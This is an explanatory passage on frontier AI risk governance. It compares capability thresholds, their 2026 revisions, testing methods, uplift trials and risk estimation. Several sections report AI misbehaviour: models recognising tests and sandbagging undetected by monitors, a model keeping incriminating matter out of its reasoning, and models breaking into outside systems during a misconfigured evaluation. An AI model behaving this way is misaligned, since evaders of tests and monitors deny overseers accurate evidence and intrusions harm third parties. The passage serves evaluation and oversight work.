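OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds concern much the same people but different tasks. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but not spread it would cross OpenAI's threshold but might not cross Anthropic's. The higher thresholds also differ. If an automated laboratory could produce only known, regulated agents without human help, OpenAI would class it as Critical, but Anthropic's threshold would not cover it because it applies to novel weapons.

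In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company has since revised, a model reached the first level if its help to actors with low to medium resources added expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold includes an estimate of risk, so a tester cannot apply it without some view of how often people would attempt an attack.

The baseline matters because the thresholds concern uplift, the extra success a person has with the model compared with other available means. Suppose novices succeed at some task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 20% with last year's AI models and 25% with a new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over last year's models. A developer could reasonably call that smaller increase insignificant, and the same could be true of every later model. A series of small increases could then make novices dangerous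 without any model crossing the threshold. Comparing each model with the tools of a fixed year prevents this. But a fixed baseline differs more each year from the tools people actually have, and in time nearly every model on the market may exceed it, including free ones that nobody can withdraw.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Faster research does not injure anyone directly. Anthropic has a threshold for it because AI that greatly accelerates AI development could bring on all the other dangers before safeguards are ready. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed in either of two situations:

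- its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of being competitive; or
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of AI research.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration by three conditions. First, it must observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, rather than, say, a larger staff or more computing power. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

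Anthropic explains doubling the rate of progress with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and progress at double the rate gives the same gain in one year. An 18-fold gain would equal only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

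By the same arithmetic, doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. If AI made algorithms improve at twice the usual rate, they would become nine times as efficient in a year. With computing power still tripling, the total gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half normal years of progress. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve at three times the usual rate. Even that assumes that twice the research effort produces twice the progress, which Anthropic points out is not necessarily true.

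OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires a much greater speedup. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI complete a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator, and by the time the company could confirm the result, the model would have been past the threshold for months. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, which a model reaches if its effect equals giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic has no comparable lower threshold for AI research in its current policy, though it notes there that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

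Only models that cross this threshold count as "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy. That status can require the company to have outsiders review its risk report, and to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

### How the thresholds changed in 2026

Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research three times in 2026. At the start of the year, the lower level in its policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper level was a dramatic acceleration of progress. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

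Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that had no entry-level threshold. A model that could do a junior researcher's job would have crossed a threshold under the old policy but might not under the new one.

The April revision resolved an ambiguity that readers had noticed. The February text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could have meant doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the rate of progress and described the change as a clarification. As the arithmetic above shows, doubling the rate of progress is more demanding, so the revision raised the threshold for anyone who had understood the text the other way.

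In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if other sources of progress produced only half their usual gains and AI made up the difference, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold would not apply because the overall rate would be unchanged. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in this case the trend might just continue. This reasoning is coherent, but the revision again made the threshold harder to cross, and it leaves out a situation in which people would depend heavily on AI to build AI. A separate threshold, for models that could plausibly sabotage the work of those who rely on them, covers part of this gap.

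It is less clear whether Anthropic raised or lowered its threshold for novel weapons. It revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern" and gave no further reason. The advanced weapons threshold it added in March 2025 concerned models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The current wording requires a more capable model, one that can take the place of a world-leading specialist. But it also covers a much wider set of people, because a private team with money and a few recent PhDs is easier to assemble than a state programme. A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing the other. The current version is easier to examine because it specifies the obstacle, the team, the size of the harm and the baseline.

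### Vague, hard to measure and easy to move

Critics object that thresholds like these are too vague to bind anyone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic quantifies "meaningful" or "significant" help. In OpenAI's governance framework, a model in the lowest biological tier can troubleshoot common failures, while one in the middle tier enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting". Two competent testers could easily place the same model in different tiers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, concludes that the document is not much of a commitment and objects that it contains almost nothing about the tests.

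Anthropic argues that being precise too early does harm, because tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and its best tests change often. It prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, though it admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. This is a good reason not to fix the tests for models that are years away, but a weaker reason not to publish the pass marks for the next model, since a developer can choose those a few months before launch.

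Measurement is harder, because even a clear threshold may have no reliable test. Anthropic wrote in July that its threshold for AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI and Anthropic both respond to doubt with caution. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Anthropic decided to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying only on its judgment of whether a model has crossed the threshold.

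This approach works well as long as the precautions are not too burdensome. OpenAI has to add some safeguards when it treats a model as High, but treating it as Critical means halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI therefore has the strongest incentive to resolve doubts in its own favour where a mistake would be worst. It nevertheless placed Astra at the Critical level.

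The most serious objection is that a company can move a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold two weeks after describing how hard it was to rule out that a model had reached it, which fits this pattern closely. OpenAI has changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Before April 2025, as Fortune reported, it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Afterwards it would consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable protections, and a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again after finding that Astra might be Critical.

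Developers reply that they are learning and that a policy nobody could correct would be worse. Some of the evidence supports them. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, which its board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. It also publicly explained its largest change, dropping its promise to meet its recommended safeguards whatever its rivals did. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The argument may be right, but it is a reason to weaken the consequences of crossing a threshold and has no bearing on where the threshold should be.

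Signatories to the Code can update their frameworks at any time, as long as they explain the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore somewhat optimistic when it says that defining the Code's tiers in advance prevents developers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. As a simple remedy, a developer that changes a threshold could judge its next model against both the old and new wording and publish both results. Outsiders could then see whether the model passed only because the threshold had changed.

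### Proposals for a common scale

An alternative to letting companies choose and change their own thresholds is for someone else to set them. The fullest recent American proposal for this is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document from November that names no author. Under this plan, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, but not manipulation. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

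This "common hazard scale" is modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Both are good precedents for having one scale and tying safeguards to each level, but they are less helpful on how to measure the hazard. A nuclear facility's category depends mainly on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can establish. An AI model's capabilities depend on the tools it has and how skilfully people use it, and they may change after release. Government scientists would face the same difficulty in measuring them as Anthropic's scientists, but without the commercial pressure to launch a product.

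Others want the government to set minimum standards and leave the frameworks to the companies. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a blueprint for holding every covered developer's framework to federal minimum standards. The following month, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute sent a letter asking the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026).

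The developers say they want something similar. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate, with standards bodies or auditors doing so voluntarily in the meantime. OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers share the same limits and prove at each one that their safeguards are adequate. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one shared metric, but left the exact thresholds open. Perplexity is easy to compare between models, but it measures general ability and does not directly show whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

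The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar gap in OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation. OpenAI worked out in some detail how federal law would override state law, but left most of the work of defining thresholds and measurement methods to the government. A common scale therefore depends on an agency with enough technical staff to write it and keep it current. Few regulators could revise a rule as quickly as Anthropic revised its policy, which went through five versions between February and July 2026. But a slower process would make it harder to change a threshold just before a launch.

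*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills now in Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to establish a system of evaluations for advanced models, and would allow the government to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring the regulator's approval before a developer can release an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

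## Testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies

A threshold is useful only if the developer can find out whether a model has reached it. Measure 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to test a model for each systemic risk, using methods that suit both the model and the risk. Some of this testing must be open-ended exploration of what the model does, because a fixed list of tests rarely reveals behaviour that its writers did not expect.

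### The main kinds of test

Most tests belong to one of five kinds. Those that most resemble real harm usually cost the most, so developers run them less often.

| Kind of test | What the testers do | What it can show | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Ask questions with known answers | Whether the model knows what specialists know | Whether anyone could put the answers to use | Experts' time to write the questions; very cheap to repeat |
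| Agent task | Give the model tools and a goal, then score what it produces | Whether it can carry out many steps alone on a computer | Physical work, and goals that are hard to score | Engineering and computing |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists attempt a harmful project with the model, or a harmless equivalent | Errors of judgement, and abilities nobody thought to test | How often the same result would occur with other people | Days of work by scarce specialists |
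| Controlled uplift trial | Randomly assign people to work with or without the model | Whether the model changes what people achieve | Results for other people, longer periods and newer models | Months of work and many paid participants |
| Propensity test | Give the model opportunities to misbehave and record what it does | What it tends to do in those situations | What it does in situations nobody has tried | Computing, and checks on automated scoring |

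Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, reports results from both question sets and agent tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a question set that includes images, the model scored 58%, while experts averaged 22%. On two agent tasks that required planning how to acquire a dangerous pathogen from start to finish, it scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable.

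Red-teaming gave less clear results. Specialists worked out catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, meaning that it was no better than a textbook or a simple web search. With so few raters, the comments are more useful than the scores. Reviewers described problems that a multiple-choice test would not have revealed: plans that ignored practical obstacles until someone challenged them, scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and dose figures that proved to be guesses.

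Anthropic also tested whether the model lets generalist biologists do a specialist's work, using a defensive task. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams are too few to measure the gap precisely. Still, the result is slightly at odds with Anthropic's conclusion that the model cannot replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon, although that threshold concerns world-leading specialists, and the specialists in this test were not at that level.

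Anthropic tests for tendencies with an automated audit, in which two other AI models investigate the model under test. They work from about 2,100 written instructions and carry out about 4,100 investigations. Each behaviour, such as deceiving users or bypassing a human approval step, receives a score of up to 10. Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. It was also more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authority that it could not verify.

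Tests of what a model knows cannot replace tests of whether it is honest under pressure. Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models on 904 prompts that pressured the model to contradict its own beliefs. When its instructions called for it, the model would write that the moon landing was faked, even though its reasoning identified the claim as false.

### The Code's standards for testing

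Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for the tests in a full risk assessment. The lighter tests between assessments do not have to meet them. The first standard is rigour, which has three parts:

- Internal validity means that the result reflects the thing under test and not a fault in the procedure. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly.
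- External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments to get past the screening that DNA suppliers carry out. It doubts that a good score means the fragments would work in a living cell.
- Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the test gets the same result. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and a reader should not make much of any gap of that size.

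The second standard concerns elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques, such as better prompts, more computing time, extra tools and further training. Their elicitation must match both the skill of the attackers in their risk scenarios and the way people will use the model. If customers will connect the model to a code editor and a web browser, a test without those tools is inadequate.

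The third standard covers the testers and their resources. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A doctorate, three years of relevant work or having designed a widely used test would indicate suitable expertise. The testers need enough computing power to repeat runs, and enough engineering help to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum testing time for most risks and methods, but not as a fixed rule.

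Testers should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, often called the "helpful-only" version. A model that refuses questions about a pathogen may still be able to answer them in detail, and an attacker may find a way past the refusal. If testers used only the public version, they could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Testing the safeguards is a separate task.

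One problem with this access is that a helpful-only version may not be the most capable one. Anthropic's red-teamers mostly used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic suspects this version also had worse scientific judgement than the final model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment.

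The tests can also cause harm. Claude models broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 while running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A contractor had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models internet access. A developer that follows the Code's advice on access therefore needs stronger containment for its tests than for its ordinary products.

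### Why a low score says more than a high one

Suppose nobody can build a certain weapon without first solving a particular kind of design problem. If a model cannot solve easy versions of that problem even with the best elicitation, it cannot do the whole job, and the developer can rule out that route to harm. A model that solves them may still fail at one of the many other steps, or the person using it may fail in the laboratory.

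A test of RNA design in Anthropic's system card is an example with a high score. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences, each with a laboratory measurement, but did not disclose what was measured. Models had to predict the measurements for new sequences and then design sequences that would score as high as possible. For comparison, Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, who each had two to three hours. Each model made eight attempts, with two hours of tool use per attempt.

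Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th percentile of the human participants at prediction and the 75th percentile at design. One of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matches top professionals at this task but has not reached the threshold for novel weapons. These conclusions are consistent because Anthropic had described the skill in advance as necessary but not sufficient. But once a model scores this well, the test offers no reassurance, so the case for safety depends on other evidence, here mostly the red-teamers' view that the model has few original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

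#### No successes in 60 attempts

A model that rarely succeeds at a task may fail every attempt in a short test, so a score of zero does not prove that the model lacks the capability. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails 60 independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. For a true rate of 5%, this is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Because this chance is below 5%, a tester who sees 60 failures in 60 attempts can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% (the exact limit is 4.9%).

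When a model fails every attempt at a task, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on its true success rate, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. The approximation is too rough for very small tests. For eight failures in eight attempts, the full formula gives an upper limit of 31%.

Whether 5% is low enough depends on the attack. A criminal who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance, has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). That is alarming for software attacks, where the criminal can easily run many attempts and see at once which one worked, but less so where every attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. The calculation also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Sixty attempts at one easy puzzle are weak evidence of how a model would do on a harder puzzle, or on the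 same puzzle with better tools.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience.

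The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

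The main measure was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference this small.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

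The trial used these models because they had scored well on biology question sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. That ability did not carry over easily to laboratory work. Models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and novices could not always spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to keep a sample sterile. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

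#### How many people a trial needs

The main result does not rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect so large a difference. But the tasks proved much harder than they expected, and the internet group's success rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

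A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 20%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, which contributes the figure 1.96, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% "power"), which contributes 0.84. Then:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)²
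= 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01
= 196

The trial needs about 200 people in each group, or 400 in all. The sample size formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups, so detecting a smaller effect takes far more people. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 people in each group. The Cambridge trial, with 153 people, already used more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

Cost is one reason to run trials on a computer instead. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 10 people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with a scientific background did coding and agent tasks. Most of the 47 did a single task. Asking each of the 10 people many questions measures those people better, but it does not show how much other novices would differ from them. No computer task can test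 whether someone can keep cells alive.

The laboratory trial also has limits. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they could not study at home. Two of the AI companies released newer models before the eight weeks ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it does give good reason to think that a model's high score on a question set can greatly overstate what a novice will achieve with its help.

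### Testing skill at AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether its models could replace its own research staff. The company used to assess this with short agent tasks, but recent models have exceeded the highest human scores on many of them. It did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's newer test, CoBench, uses real problems that its engineers have solved. The model has to diagnose a fault using the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood before anyone had found the cause. Another model grades the answer against the cause that the engineers later identified. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, slightly behind Claude Opus 5 and ahead of Mythos 5.

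CoBench is a good example of a test for ruling out danger, because Anthropic named a score that a dangerous model should reach, 85%, and Mythos 5.1 did not reach it. That threshold is a judgement, however, and a lower score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Anthropic noticed that Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations than the budget allowed, though it thinks this had little effect. The test also concerns faults with a known cause, whereas much of research consists of deciding which problem to work on.

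METR tested the same model from outside for 10 business days, half the period that the Code suggests, although it drew mainly on other evidence, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. Its findings appear in the system card. METR used three tests:

- In Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Opus 5.
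- In Sunlight, which involves open-ended research and a written report, it performed below expert level.
- In a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments, it was also below expert level.

The model performed best when it got quick, clear feedback and less well when it had to use judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers.

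Anthropic gives most weight to informal evidence from its staff, who used Mythos 5.1 for their daily work before release and found that it did not seem close to replacing them. Daily use is more realistic than any test can be, but outsiders cannot repeat it, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff estimated that an earlier model had made them about four times as productive, which METR suspects was an overestimate. Over the eight weeks of the Cambridge trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it did.

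### How testing goes wrong

#### Weak elicitation

A test underestimates a model when the testers do not elicit its best performance. The usual sign is that the score jumps when they change something other than the model. In a second version of the RNA task, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight graded reports of earlier attempts by an older model, raised the time limit from two hours to 24, and doubled the amount of text it could work with. Its results improved on every measure. A developer that ran only the short version would have underestimated what a patient user could achieve.

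Some remedies are simple. In one of Anthropic's tests of software attacks, a program prompts the model to keep trying whenever it gives up early. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, records flexible limits on how long a model can work and scoring that counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Under that scoring rule, a model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt solves the task 67% of the time.

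Elicitation can also overstate what a novice could do with a model, since a team of professional testers may get results that a novice never would. The Code sensibly errs towards assuming a skilled user, but when a threshold concerns novices, developers also need evidence from tests with novices.

#### Tests that every new model passes

A test is saturated when new models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, or between safe and dangerous models. Developers then retire it and build a harder one, but it is getting difficult to do this fast enough. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, the newest automated test that Anthropic used for novel weapons was the RNA task, introduced in May 2026. By September, Mythos 5.1 performed as well on it as the best human participants.

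Saturation can also make it easy to set aside an unwelcome result. Anthropic tests whether its models can run an influence campaign by themselves, and the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but a developer that discounts its own measurement should either replace it soon or act as if the model had reached the tier.

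#### Leaked test data

If a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Published question sets are most at risk. A typical sign is a much better score on the published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty. The best defence is to keep the material private, which Anthropic cites as a reason to trust the results of the RNA task.

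Training a model on tasks similar to those in a test also inflates its score, though less than training on the test itself, and keeping the test secret does not prevent this. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had optimised its models for tasks like the NanoGPT competition. If so, the models' skill would be real but narrow, and the score would overstate their ability at AI research in general.

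#### Models that recognise tests

Leading models can often distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better under test than in use, a propensity test will make it look safer than it is. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. That would be worse, because developers use low scores as evidence to rule out a danger. Developers who follow the Code must minimise this risk.

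One way developers check whether a model recognises that it is being tested is to read its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers, for remarks about tests or graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, and separately flags cases where it acts on that reasoning in a way that would distort the result. This method finds only what the model writes down. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, the model did so and the monitors did not detect it. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this unprompted, but the experiment shows that the monitors could miss it. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, which is only mildly reassuring because Anthropic also found the model unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

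Other checks do not depend on what the model writes. Testers can compare its scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on harmless tasks that need the same skills, and investigate any unexplained gap. They can train it further on the dangerous tasks, which may bring out an ability it was holding back. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating the situation as a test.

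Developers can also make their tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how easily models recognise a particular test. It includes transcripts from the tests in current system cards and from real use, and it works with any test written for Inspect, a widely used testing program. A developer could use it to identify its most obvious tests and give the results of those tests less weight.

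Developers can make tests more realistic by using tasks from everyday work, which resemble real use much more closely than invented scenarios do. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the flags come from a monitoring system, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so part of the improvement could reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

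## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is

The risk from a model depends on what tests measure, and also on how many people want to misuse the model, which safeguards they face and how well the victims can defend themselves. Claude Mythos 5.1 outscored experts on virology questions, but that score alone is not enough to estimate whether a biological attack has become slightly more likely or ten times more likely.

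Developers sometimes add safeguards without knowing how large a risk is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out misuse for biological weapons. That was a sensible precaution, but a developer still needs some idea of the size of the risk to decide how much protection is enough.

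The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore adds two steps to testing. Under Measure 3.3, the developer models each risk: it takes the scenarios it has already written and works out, with state-of-the-art methods, how the model's abilities could lead to harm. Under Measure 3.4, it estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can take several forms:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical";
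- a matrix that rates probability and severity separately, for example "unlikely" and "high";
- numbers, either as ranges (a percentage and a sum in euros) or as a full probability distribution.

Combining probability and severity into a single score can hide how severe the harm could be. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing €10 billion and a certain loss of €10 million have the same expected loss, but the first could ruin a company or a public service and the second probably would not. A risk matrix records probability and severity separately, but each cell can cover a wide range. If "unlikely" means 1% to 10% and "high" means €100 million to €1 billion, the expected loss within that cell ranges from €1 million to €100 million.

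### Putting numbers on a scenario

The quantitative method has five steps.

1. Split the scenario into stages, each of which can succeed or fail once the earlier ones have succeeded.
2. Set a baseline: how many people try without the model, how often each stage succeeds, and what a completed attack costs.
3. Estimate how the model changes each of these figures.
4. Multiply the figures together, with and without the model, and subtract one result from the other.
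5. Repeat the calculation across the plausible range of every input.

The figures in this example are invented. Each year, 200 criminal groups make one attempt each to extort money from a company. A group has a 20% chance of breaking in. If it does, it has a 25% chance of spreading through the network unnoticed, and if it spreads, a 40% chance of disabling enough machines to stop the business. Each attempt therefore has a 2% chance of success (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40), and each success costs €5 million. A new AI model raises the chance of breaking in from 20% to 30% and changes nothing else, so the chance of success rises to 3%.

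Without the model: 200 × 0.02 × €5 million = €20 million a year
With the model: 200 × 0.03 × €5 million = €30 million a year
Added harm: €10 million a year

Suppose experts are unsure how much the model helps, and estimate the chance of success with it at between 2.2% and 6%. The added harm is then between €2 million and €40 million a year. A developer can still make some decisions with a range that wide. A filter that costs €500,000 a year and prevents half of the added harm is worth having even at the bottom of the range. If the filter cost €10 million a year, the developer would need better evidence to decide.

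Splitting the attack into stages also shows where an estimate could go wrong. If the model raised the success rate of each of the three stages by a fifth, overall success would rise to about 3.5%, more than if it improved one stage by half. A test that covered only break-ins would miss most of that increase. The number of attackers can matter even more. If the model raised overall success to 3% and also drew in another 100 groups, the added harm would be €25 million instead of €10 million.

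Every input to an estimate has a range. Multiplying all the highest values, and then all the lowest, gives too wide a range for the harm, because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Analysts usually run a simulation instead. A computer draws one value for each input from its range, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times, which shows how often the harm exceeds any given amount. The simulation has to include links between the inputs. A model that makes break-ins easier probably also attracts more criminals, and an analyst who treats the two as independent will underestimate the worst cases.

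### Where the inputs come from

Police and insurance records can supply a baseline for common crimes. Experiments are the best source for the model's effect, but they often leave a wide range of plausible values. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, the success rate with AI was plausibly between 0.74 and 2.62 times the rate without it. If 5% of novices would complete a given stage without AI, between 3.7% and 13.1% could complete it with AI.

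The chance that a safeguard fails depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts are independent, each has about a 7% chance of success. A developer that used 7% to model an attacker with ten attempts would understate the chance of failure about sevenfold.

A safeguard may also be off. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026. Any estimate from that period that assumed the filters covered everyone was wrong, no matter how well the filters had been tested. An explicit model makes such an error easy to correct, because the analyst can change one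 input and recalculate.

Where there are no records or experiments, developers have to ask experts. A careful elicitation starts with an exact question, such as how many of 100 groups with certain skills would succeed within a year. Each expert privately gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, with reasons. The organisers then show everyone the anonymous answers and let the experts revise their own. Answering in private first makes it harder for one confident person to set the figure for the whole group. The organisers can also include questions whose answers they already know, to find out which experts are overconfident.

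A casual survey is much weaker evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its models used a survey about model use in its chapter on automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also cited METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys, in which things people call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. METR concluded that the chapter did not adequately support its conclusion.

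### Safety cases

The main alternative to a calculation is a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Its author states a conclusion, breaks it into claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. A reader who disagrees can point to the claim that fails.

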